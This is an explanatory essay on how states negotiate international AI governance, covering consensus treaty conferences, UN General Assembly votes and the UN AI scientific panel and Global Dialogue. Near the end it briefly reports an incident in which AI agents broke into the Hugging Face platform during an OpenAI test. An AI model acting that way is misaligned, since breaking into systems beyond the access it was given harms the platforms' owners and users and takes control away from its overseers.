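# Minilateral, club and plenary formats in international AI governance diplomacy

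## Diplomatic formats and the commitments they produce

States negotiate the agreements, standards and institutions they use to manage artificial intelligence across borders. The formats of these negotiations differ in who may take part, how participants decide, who sets the agenda, and whether the body outlives the meeting. States used three different formats between 9 and 19 November 2026. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a French-led text on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full wording. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. On 19 November, Presidents Xi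 Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen, where Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Only the Shenzhen meeting included both the United States and China, and Xinhua reported no agreement on AI from it.

Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expected this fragmentation. They argued that AI would come under a "regime complex", a set of overlapping arrangements with none in charge of the others. They reasoned that governing AI involves different tasks, some of which need every state and others only a few capable or like-minded ones, and that treaties take too long. They also warned of gaps, duplication, and states that dislike one body turning to another.

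### How formats differ

A format can let only a few states draft a commitment but allow many to join it. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich states, adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) counts nine non-members that had also adhered to it by 2024, and therefore classes it as open, along with the UN resolutions on AI and the AI summits. Openness in this sense gives states the right to sign, but not necessarily a say over the wording.

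Under a consensus rule, participants adopt a text when none of them formally objects. This is weaker than unanimous approval, because a state can dislike the text and stay silent. But every participant still has a veto, so the wording tends to drift toward what the most reluctant one will accept. In return, no participant can easily claim to have been overruled. At a treaty conference, consensus settles only the text. Each state then decides whether to sign and ratify, and a state that did not object to the text may never join.

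Under majority voting, no single state can block a resolution. This allows bolder wording but leaves the losing side unpersuaded. States often avoid a vote even where the rules allow one. In 2024, for example, the UN General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote, one promoted by the United States and the other by China.

With opt-in signature, a host or lead group drafts a text, consults on it, and invites others to sign. Nobody can block the text, and it does not commit anyone who doesn't sign. The Paris AI summit of February 2025 ended with a statement of this kind. More than 60 countries endorsed it, Natorski reports, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined. Under a consensus rule, either refusal would have forced the host to weaken the statement or abandon it.

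Whoever writes the first draft mostly controls the agenda. Any member of the General Assembly can submit a draft, while at a summit the host usually writes it, often well before delegates arrive. The first summit in the REAIM series on military uses of AI drew more than 2,000 delegates to The Hague in 2023, but the Dutch government had begun preparing and negotiating the joint commitment before the summit opened.

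A permanent body has a secretariat, a budget and a next meeting, so it can check whether members kept their earlier commitments. Follow-up to an ad hoc meeting depends on the next host's interest. A body can also fall between these two formats. Fourteen states and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, and it grew to 29 members while struggling with uncertain funding and an unclear mandate. In 2024 it tied itself more closely to the OECD.

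The role of companies is the feature most particular to AI diplomacy, because companies build the models. Natorski, using evidence up to mid-2025, finds that companies and civil society groups attended, commented and sometimes helped with early drafts, but states set the agenda and settled the text. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies made their pledge in a separate document. By contrast, chief executives and heads of government both signed the French-led text of November 2026, though many of the developers' promises appear in a separate passage.

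Four formats recur in AI diplomacy. Conference diplomacy is the negotiation of an agreed text, often a treaty, among many states. Parliamentary diplomacy is public debate and voting in a standing assembly of states; despite its name, it does not refer to diplomacy by members of parliament. Both are plenary formats, open to all states or to all members of a large organisation. A minilateral group is a small set of states that matter most to a problem or already agree on it. A club gives its members a benefit that it can withhold from outsiders, or penalises outsiders.

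| Format | Who takes part | How it decides | Who sets the agenda | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference diplomacy | All states, or all members of a large organisation | Usually consensus, then ratification state by state | The states, in a mandate they agree beforehand | Until the text is ready; a treaty may create a standing body |
| Parliamentary diplomacy | All members of the assembly | Majority vote, or adoption without a vote | Any member that tables a draft | Permanent |
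| Minilateral group | A few states | Usually consensus among the few | The members, or whoever holds the chair | Varies |
| Club | States that accept the terms of entry | Rules that the founders write | Mostly the founders | As long as the benefit is worth having |

Real cases do not always fit a single format. A minilateral group becomes a club when its members get something that outsiders cannot, and Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain coalition behind the San Francisco Declaration, is somewhere near that point. The AI summit series, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and goes to Geneva in June 2027, combines features of several formats.

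### How to judge a commitment

A binding commitment is an obligation under international law, normally in a treaty in force for the state concerned. A working commitment has no legal force, but it is specific enough for someone to carry out and for someone else to check. Much of what diplomats sign is neither legally binding nor that specific.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) treats the legalization of international commitments as a matter of degree, measured on three scales that can vary independently: obligation, precision and delegation.

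Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the states that accept it, so that others can judge their conduct under international law. It ranges from an unconditional duty to an explicit denial of any legal intent, and drafters have many ways of softening a treaty between these extremes. The UN climate convention of the 1990s requires parties to act, but lets them take their own national priorities and circumstances into account. Members of the International Monetary Fund agree under its articles to "endeavor" to follow certain policies. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it judges that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

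Precision is how clearly a rule specifies the conduct it requires. When a rule is very imprecise, nobody can tell whether a state has complied. Vagueness does less damage inside a country, where courts can give a vague standard a definite meaning over time. States seldom share such a court, and the governments that a vague rule is supposed to restrain generally interpret it themselves.

Delegation is the authority states give third parties to interpret and apply rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Dispute settlement ranges from courts with binding judgments, through arbitration and mediation, down to bargaining. Implementation ranges from binding regulations with central enforcement, through monitoring and publicity, down to forums that only host talks.

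Abbott and colleagues rate each of the three scales high or low, which gives eight combinations, and find examples of all eight. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is binding but very general. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the East–West accord on security in Europe, has no legal force but is much more precise than many treaties. The G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, scores low on all three.

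They do not claim that higher is better. A binding text allows an injured state to make legal claims and seek legal remedies, while a non-binding one leaves it with political pressure. They leave open whether that difference changes what governments do, at least where no third party has authority. Their evidence that it does is indirect. States take great care over whether a text binds them, so states evidently believe that it matters.

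The three scales also deliberately leave out content. A declaration without legal force could have the same substance as a treaty. Judging substance requires another concept, depth. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) define depth, for practical purposes, as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

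Downs and colleagues criticized the "managerial" school, scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes who had found that states mostly comply with treaties without any threat of punishment. The managerialists attributed the lapses to ambiguous texts, weak administrations and changed circumstances. Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but disputed the inference that enforcement is unnecessary. They argued that states choose which treaties to make and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Their paper compares states to a school orchestra that plays with few mistakes after losing three quarters of its rehearsals. One should check whether the orchestra has switched to easier music before concluding that rehearsals are useless.

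A model in the same paper shows why deep agreements are hard to sustain. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent and sign a treaty that cuts both by the same amount. Either can gain by cheating until the other retaliates by raising its own tariff again. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent if each side values the next period at 95 percent of the present one. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, and the argument concerns agreements to do less of something each side would rather keep doing, such as protecting its industries or adding weapons.

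Measuring an agreement's depth requires estimating what would have happened without it. Downs and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on conditions at signing or on the trend before it, and call both methods crude. Both are probably cruder still for AI, because practice changes within months. A government that tests no models when it signs might have started within the year anyway.

Two invented clauses on model testing show how far legal form and depth can part. Suppose that this one stands in a ratified treaty:

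> Each Party shall endeavour, as appropriate and in the light of its national circumstances, to promote the testing of advanced AI models.

And suppose that this one stands in a declaration whose signatories expressly rule out any legal effect:

> From 1 March 2027 each participating government will ensure that no company in its territory releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until a testing institute from another participating country has had thirty days' access to it. The institute will publish a summary of its findings within sixty days.

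The treaty clause is legally binding, but it is hard to imagine conduct that would clearly break it, since a government that did nothing could cite its circumstances. It requires almost no change in what governments do. The clause in the declaration is not legally enforceable, but a journalist could check whether governments had met its deadline. It delegates a little authority to the foreign institute. It would also require large changes, since many governments would need new powers over their companies and all of them would have to admit another country's testers. The declaration's clause is easier to abandon, because a government that dropped it would breach no law and owe no reparation.

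A commitment can also be precise without being deep. A clause requiring each government to publish the name of its testing institute by 1 March would be precise, but it would change almost nothing in a country that already has such an institute. Abbott and colleagues similarly note that people who normally drive at 50 miles per hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55.

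The remaining measure is participation, meaning how many states join and whether they include the ones that matter most. Participation tends to fall as depth increases, because fewer governments will sign a text that requires more of them. A long list of signatories can therefore indicate success or show that the text required very little.

### What AI safety cooperation could ask of states

Five tasks come up again and again, and they differ a good deal in what they cost a government.

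- Shared testing methods. Governments agree on how to measure, for instance, whether a model would help an amateur to build a weapon, so that a result in one country means the same in another. This takes money and staff time, and otherwise asks for little.
- Incident reports. Governments or companies tell one another when a model causes serious harm or slips out of its operators' control. Whoever reports exposes its own failure, or that of a company it would like to protect.
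- Access for evaluators. Outside testers examine a model, sometimes before release. The developer has to open up a valuable and secret product, possibly to foreigners.
- Limits on development. States prohibit or delay certain training runs, capabilities or releases. The cost falls directly on whoever is ahead or hopes to catch up, and it is worst if a rival cheats.
- Verification. Someone establishes whether states and companies are keeping their other promises, perhaps by inspecting data centres or the records of computing use. This needs the most delegation.

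The text the Dutch government published in November 2026 contains promises or at least encouraging language on all of these except limits on development.

How much a signature matters for any of these tasks depends on who builds the models. Klein and Patrick wrote in 2024 that a handful of countries had most of the development of advanced AI systems and chips, and at the frontier the number is now close to two. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, and Meta and xAI, also American, are among the other large developers. Their main competitors are Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Xiaomi, which are especially strong in open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Companies elsewhere, such as Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, build capable models but are some way behind. An agreement on frontier AI among a hundred states would miss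 most of the activity it was meant to govern if it left out the United States and China, while an agreement between those two alone could cover nearly all of it. Wider membership may still be useful for shared testing methods or incident reports, because people almost everywhere use the models and are harmed by their failures.

The same questions apply to a UN resolution, a treaty, a supply-chain coalition and a summit declaration. Who joined, and did they include the states with frontier developers? What did they promise, and is it legally binding? Is the promise precise enough that two honest officials would agree on whether a government had kept it? Who checks compliance, and can they see what a government would prefer to hide? What did the signatories do afterwards that they would not have done otherwise?

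## Conference diplomacy and treaties negotiated by consensus

In the oldest form of conference diplomacy, governments call a conference to write a single treaty and send delegates with authority to sign it. The United Nations calls this the traditional method of making treaties and cites the Hague Conferences of 1899 and 1907 as early examples. Standing organisations now negotiate many treaties themselves, partly because it costs less.

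*Conference Diplomacy*, a well-known manual by the Dutch diplomat Johan Kaufmann (1968), covers practical questions such as how a delegation gets its own proposal adopted or another's rejected, and how a secretariat can influence the result. *Prologue*, the opening chapter of a later edition (Kaufmann, 1996), describes conference diplomacy as in a sense an extension of parliamentary diplomacy, the name early writers gave to the work of the UN General Assembly. The main difference is that an assembly can vote and move on, whereas a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so a treaty conference has reason to keep bargaining with those that hold out.

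Kaufmann also defined negotiation broadly. His definition, quoted in Movsisyan's *Decision making by consensus in international organizations as a form of negotiation*, covers all the talks and contacts that serve a conference's objectives, so it includes both speeches in the main hall and conversations over coffee.

### The law of the sea method

According to the United Nations (2014), the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea (1973–1982) was the first major conference to rely on consensus. Conferences in 1958 and 1960 had failed to agree on how wide a country's territorial sea could be. States disagreed about fishing rights, the edge of the continental shelf and who could mine the deep seabed. Beesley (1983), Canada's ambassador to the conference, recalls in *The Negotiating Strategy of UNCLOS III* that Britain and Iceland, both NATO members, had confronted each other over fish.

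The major powers wanted a short agenda. Developing countries, joined by Canada and Norway, argued that nobody could settle one issue without the others, and they got a very broad one. This led to the package deal, under which every agreement on a single issue stayed provisional until the whole treaty was ready. The naval powers, for instance, got passage through straits, and coastal states got control of fishing out to 200 miles. The states also decided to write one treaty instead of several, because after 1958 some governments had accepted only the parts they liked. Beesley admits that Canada, which ratified only the convention on the continental shelf, was one of them. The 1982 treaty allows reservations only where one of its articles expressly permits them.

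The conference negotiated its package under a "gentleman's agreement" that the General Assembly approved in 1973. Delegates promised to make every effort to reach consensus and not to vote on substance until those efforts had failed. Declaring that consensus efforts had failed required a two-thirds majority of those voting, and that majority had to include more than half of the states taking part in the session.

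The prospect of a vote still affected the bargaining. Beesley describes how the coastal and landlocked states kept counting each other's members. Neither group expected to win a vote, but each wanted to show that it held more than a third of the seats, enough to stop the other from winning, and so to invite the other to negotiate.

The conference opened with no draft treaty and many rival proposals from a preparatory committee. At first it relied on a general wish for success to produce compromises, an approach the political scientist Barry Buzan called passive consensus. Movsisyan, summarising Buzan's work, says that delegations held out as long as they could in the hope that the other side would concede first. By 1975 the talks were stuck.

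The conference got out of this impasse by using a single negotiating text. In 1975 it asked the chairmen of its three main committees each to write one draft covering their own subjects. They had no instructions on substance and could choose among the proposals or write something new. Buzan (1981), in *Negotiating by Consensus*, stresses that nobody had negotiated the text and that it committed no one. It gave delegates one article on each point to argue about instead of several, which drew them away from their opening positions. A text that ignored the main currents of opinion would have been useless, but within that limit the chairmen had great influence over the outcome.

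Later rules increased this influence. From 1977 the conference's officers agreed not to change the draft unless a proposed change had widespread and substantial support. Previously a state could stop progress by refusing to agree to anything, but now it had to find allies to remove an article it disliked. Formally, every state still had to consent in the end.

Much of the detailed bargaining took place in small official and private groups. Two of the private groups, led by the Norwegian Jens Evensen and the Mexican Jorge Castañeda, drafted several of the treaty's main provisions and kept no records. Beesley regrets the gap this left in the history but thinks the delegates might never have agreed if they had been speaking for the record.

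The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea failed to reach consensus on one subject, the rules for mining the deep seabed. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, objected to the rules and proposed 66 pages of amendments. A group of twelve smaller rich countries sought a compromise until the last day. In April 1982 the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the conference adopted the treaty by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Beesley estimates that delegates had agreed on at least 97 percent of the articles by consensus.

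The treaty came into force in 1994, 27 years after the first proposal, and had 166 parties by late 2014, counting the European Union. The United States has never joined, although according to the United Nations article, states generally judge one another's conduct by the treaty even when one of them is not a party. Buzan mentions one specialist, Edward Miles, who had argued that nobody should attempt such a process again.

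### Why consensus attracts reluctant states and gives each a veto

A government that expects to lose votes has little reason to attend a conference that decides by voting. This applies to great powers as much as to small minorities, because under one state, one vote, a hundred small countries can outvote the two or three that would bear most of the burden. Consensus removes that danger. According to the lawyer Jonathan Charney, whom Movsisyan quotes, it particularly suits powerful states because they could hardly persuade others to accept a system that openly gave them more votes. Consensus keeps states formally equal, but in practice the result reflects how much each state matters.

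Movsisyan also quotes the diplomacy scholar Geoff Berridge on how supporters of a proposal can respond when a state threatens to use the veto that consensus gives it. They can offer the state something it wants on another subject, make it fear isolation, or water down the proposal, which is the only one of the three options that necessarily weakens the agreement.

The law of the sea package secured agreement mostly through concessions on other subjects. Movsisyan's example of isolating objectors comes from NATO, which also decides by consensus. In 2003 France, Germany and Belgium formally objected to a plan for Turkey's defence ahead of the war in Iraq. The United States had the question moved to a committee on which France did not sit. Germany then dropped its objection, and Belgium, left alone, gave way too.

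### The Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence was the first treaty on AI meant to bind states. It requires parties to ensure that activities involving AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

All 46 Council of Europe members negotiated the AI convention, together with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico. China did not take part. Civil society groups and companies had observer status, but early in 2023 the negotiators moved the drafting into a group open only to prospective parties. Foreign ministers adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September.

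The hardest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover companies. The United States wanted the treaty's duties to fall on public authorities, leaving governments free to decide what to do about the private sector. The European Commission wanted companies covered as well. The resulting Article 3 applies the convention in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party must "address" the risks in a manner consistent with the treaty's purpose. It declares whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

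The clause allowed everyone to accept the same text while still disagreeing. One party can comply with a law that binds every AI developer, and another with voluntary guidelines. Most advanced AI comes from companies that are not acting for a government, so this choice between binding and voluntary rules covers most of what the treaty might have regulated.

Governments also kept their security services largely outside the convention. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. The treaty excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exclusion matters for frontier AI because some of the dangers that concern safety researchers arise while a company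 is still training and testing a model.

A Conference of the Parties will oversee the convention once it is in force. Each party must send it a report within two years of joining and periodically after that. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes a body that would interpret the treaty, monitor how governments carry it out and perhaps develop shared expectations over time, but would not be a court or a sanctioning authority.

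Portfolio found that the body did not yet exist in September 2026, because the treaty was not in force. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and others had signed, but only the European Union, which is not a member of the Council, had deposited its ratification. The treaty therefore needed at least four more ratifications, including at least three from members.

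Of the questions set out earlier, the convention is strongest on form because it is a proper treaty, but for now signatories have only the general duty under the law of treaties not to defeat its object and purpose. One of the two countries with leading frontier developers has signed but not ratified it, and the other had no part in it. Its provisions on companies are so imprecise that two honest officials could easily disagree about whether a government had complied. Checks on compliance depend on reports that governments write about themselves. The convention contains nothing on shared tests, incident reports between states or access for outside evaluators.

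Depth is harder to judge before the treaty is in force, but the early signs are weak. The European Union had already passed its AI Act, which covers companies directly, before it signed, so ratification required little more of it. It is hard to name anything the United States has done differently because it signed. Portfolio cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty in form that has so far worked mainly as a signal, giving governments credit for supporting human rights without yet forcing them to change their laws. This could change if a Conference of the Parties starts to press its members for detail, and Portfolio suggests that some governments may be slow to ratify for that reason.

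### Autonomous weapons in Geneva and New York

The convention excludes national defence, which left military AI to other negotiations. States have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human control, in parallel in Geneva and New York. In Geneva they work by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, while in New York they vote on resolutions in the UN General Assembly.

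Talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and moved to a formal group of government experts in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. In 2023 the parties to the convention asked the experts to work out the elements of a possible instrument in time for a review conference in November 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

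About 100 countries came to the UN talks in Geneva wanting binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had formally proposed opening treaty negotiations, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. Russia's procedural objections forced the chair to cancel some of the week's formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Delegates argued for hours over a few words and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

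The states at the conference agreed that the experts would spend two years developing an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Reactions differed. Deen's (2026) headline was *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but regretted that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states were applying the rest of the treaty (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). A diplomat from a country that favours new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse (InfoCom, *ΟΗΕ*, 2026).

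Under the slightly broader mandate, the experts may now develop an instrument, whereas before they could only work on its elements. They must still agree by consensus, and opponents of a binding treaty are not required to accept one in 2028.

Votes in New York came much faster. Each autumn since 2023, the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons. All UN members sit on the committee, and the full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions a few weeks later.

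| Year | First Committee vote | What the resolution did |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | Asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and report on them |
| 2024 | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining | Set up informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | Urged the Geneva experts to finish the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations |
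| 2026 | 163 for | Called for negotiation of an instrument |

The 2026 figure comes from *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, published by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty. Support has stayed nearly level even though the requests have become stronger. But the United States, which voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, joined Russia and Israel in voting against in 2025. China abstained in all three years.

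These totals probably overstate how many governments want strict rules. Only about 100 governments in Geneva favoured binding law soon, some 60 fewer than had voted for the resolution a few weeks earlier. A government risks very little by voting for a call to negotiate, especially if it expects others to block the negotiation.

The Assembly therefore produced a majority, a report and a forum for states that are not parties to the Geneva convention. Supporters could also cite the votes, as the International Committee of the Red Cross did after the review conference when it urged states to act on the call made by the 163. It is hard to know whether the votes helped to secure the new mandate, since the earlier one was due to end anyway. In Geneva the states that make and use the weapons stayed in the talks and accepted a text, but after more than ten years that text still restricts no weapon,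 and the Assembly has not yet produced a rule that would oblige armies to change their conduct either.

### Consensus and the lowest common denominator

Both cases seem to support the usual criticism of consensus, that the most reluctant state sets the wording. About 100 states wanted binding rules on weapons but got a promise to consider the question. The treaty lets governments decide whether it covers companies, although the European Commission wanted them included.

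The law of the sea treaty is hard to reconcile with the criticism that consensus produces weak treaties. Delegates agreed on nearly all of it by consensus, yet it limited what states could claim, created new rights for landlocked countries and included a system for settling disputes. This was probably because delegates could trade concessions across dozens of subjects and knew that a vote was possible if they failed to agree. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons cover one subject, on which some powerful states want no binding rule, and delegates cannot fall back on a vote. A state there loses almost nothing by blocking agreement, and supporters of strong rules have little to offer except weaker wording. The criticism seems right about consensus alone, but much less so about consensus combined with a wide agenda and the possibility of a vote.

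Defenders of consensus reply that strong rules are worth little if the main powers reject them. The best evidence comes from anti-personnel mines. In the 1990s, consensus talks under the same Geneva convention restricted mines but did not ban them, so states that wanted a ban negotiated one outside the convention and opened it for signature in 1997. Its members have destroyed tens of millions of mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2024 the United States sent mines to Ukraine. Five members that border Russia have since left the treaty, citing the Russian threat.

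A treaty without the main powers can still change a good deal, though it may not survive a serious threat from one of them. Its effect depends on what its members have to give up. A country that clears its own minefields protects its own people whatever Russia does. A country with no frontier AI developer gives up nothing by promising to limit frontier AI, and its promise makes nobody safer. The argument for consensus is therefore stronger for limits on AI development than for limits on weapons. Limits on AI development would need American and Chinese consent under any decision rule, so letting either country block a text adds little difficulty. The drawback of a consensus conference is that every other state can block the text too.

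The defence of consensus is weaker where it assumes that states which win concessions will then join. The United States won a softer text of the AI convention and signed it in 2024, but had not ratified it two years later. The law of the sea conference accommodated American interests for most of a decade before a new president rejected the outcome. In both cases, a new government had to decide on ratification after its predecessors had won the concessions. A conference that takes many years almost inevitably runs this risk, and it cannot withdraw the concessions afterwards without reopening the text.

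InfoCom reported that some observers and former military officials now say states should be ready to consider a process on autonomous weapons outside the Geneva framework. Even the threat of one could be useful, because it would give the Geneva talks something like the vote that the law of the sea conference held in reserve. The United States and Russia would have to choose between limited influence over rules they dislike and none. But both declined to join the mine ban, so the threat may not worry them much.

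## Parliamentary diplomacy and votes at the United Nations

Dean Rusk gave parliamentary diplomacy its classic definition in a 1955 article subtitled "Debate vs. Negotiation". He had run the US State Department's work on the UN and later became Secretary of State. He described parliamentary diplomacy as negotiation among many states that has at least four features. It takes place in a standing organisation whose interests are wider than the item under discussion. Its debates are regular, public and open to the press. Rules of procedure govern the debate, and delegates can exploit them to help or hinder a proposal. It ends in formal conclusions, usually resolutions, reached by some kind of majority vote.

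These features change how delegates bargain. A government that loses one vote can later offer its support on another subject, because the organisation is permanent. Delegates may aim their speeches at voters at home as much as at the people in the room. Supporters of a text do not need to win over the last holdouts.

Philip Jessup, an international lawyer who had represented the United States at the UN, addressed the third feature in lectures at The Hague. *Parliamentary diplomacy* (Jessup, 1956) examines whether the rules of procedure in UN bodies are law, which an assembly must obey until it changes them, or a convenience that a majority can set aside. The distinction matters to a state that is about to lose a vote, because procedure sometimes decides the outcome.

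### What the Assembly and the Security Council can do

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly may discuss almost any international question and make recommendations, but these do not oblige states to change their policies. It can also create new bodies. Decisions on most subjects need a simple majority of those voting, but "important questions" such as the budget need two-thirds.

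The Assembly generally cannot bind its members. The main exception is the budget, because members must pay the share it sets for them. The Assembly approved $3.45 billion for 2026, according to the United Nations, after the Secretary-General proposed cutting funds by 15 percent and staff by nearly 19 percent. Even so, members owed a record $1.57 billion in regular dues at the end of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026). Any new AI body therefore has to compete for a shrinking amount of cash.

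The Security Council has fifteen members, and its decisions bind every UN member. It can impose sanctions or authorise force when it finds a threat to peace. It has sometimes set general rules, as in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to have laws that stop non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In principle the Council could require states to control dangerous AI models in the same way. But a decision needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China.

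### From consensus to contested votes

The United States proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI, which was adopted by consensus in March 2024 with more than 120 states as co-sponsors. The resolution covers only non-military AI. States agreed to promote safe, secure and trustworthy systems and to help developing countries benefit from them. The strongest passage calls for an end to the use of systems that cannot comply with international human rights law, but each government decides for itself which systems those are.

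China followed in July with a resolution on capacity-building, meaning help for developing countries to acquire and use AI. About 140 states backed it. The United States supported it too, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN the most representative and inclusive forum for governing AI and criticised American plans to restrict investment in Chinese AI companies.

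The two powers could probably support each other's texts because neither gave anything up. The resolutions set no deadlines for governments and assign no one to check compliance. In the terms used earlier, they score low on obligation, precision and delegation, and it is hard to find a policy that either government changed because of them.

Later votes concerned institutions, and agreement became harder.

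| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Consensus |
| July 2024 | China-led resolution on capacity-building | Consensus |
| August 2025 | Creation of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | Consensus |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's members | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstaining |
| November 2026 | Russian-led draft on the panel and the Dialogue, in committee | 79 for, 57 against |

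In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that included plans for a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The General Assembly set the terms for both in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would have 40 experts to assess the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance would bring governments together with companies, researchers and civil society groups.

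The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often speaks jointly with China, said it had shown considerable flexibility in the negotiations. A late change gave the Dialogue a little more weight. Its co-chairs must now consult governments after the second session to reach "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The outcome of those consultations will feed into a review of the Compact.

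The Trump administration let this resolution pass without a vote. At the same meeting the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, so it was evidently willing to vote alone.

The United States objected when the Assembly came to appoint the panel's members in February 2026. The Assembly had already put the appointments on its agenda and sent them to the full membership without a committee stage. An American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called both the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members recorded no vote.

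America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the appointments, as did Russia and China, according to AP (2026). The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent. UN Secretary-General António Guterres replied that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The panel includes two American and two Chinese members. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member.

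### The panel's work and the first Dialogue

The panel, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, prepared a preliminary report in three months and published it about a week before the Dialogue opened. In it, the panel warned that current safeguards could not keep pace with the growth in AI's capabilities, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

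By late September the panel had also called for stronger protections in response to an incident in which AI agents broke into the online platform Hugging Face during a test by OpenAI, according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026). The response was fast by UN standards. But the panel's job is to synthesise existing research, and it has no power to inspect a model or demand a company's records, so for incidents like this one it depends on what the company and outside investigators publish.

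The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,000 people from 170 countries took part (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). The organisers had received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first (IT-Online, 2026, *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*). The submissions came from whoever chose to write, so they are not a survey of world opinion, but they suggest that a body made up of governments will give safety less attention than the researchers and campaigners around it would like.

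The Dialogue ended with a general call for inclusive and collaborative governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Participants asked for a move from abstract ethics to implementation. Under the 2025 resolution, the co-chairs summarise each session and governments do not negotiate a declaration. Governments therefore took on no new duties to one another, and nobody can check whether the meeting changed what they do. The second session will be in New York in May 2027, Xinhua reported, a month before the Geneva summit in the separate AI summit series.

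Annalena Baerbock, the German politician who was then president of the Assembly, said that week in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The UN also launched a commission on AI there. Its members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Its task is to widen access to AI and build trust, and it has no regulatory role. Civil society groups protested that the commission had no place for them.

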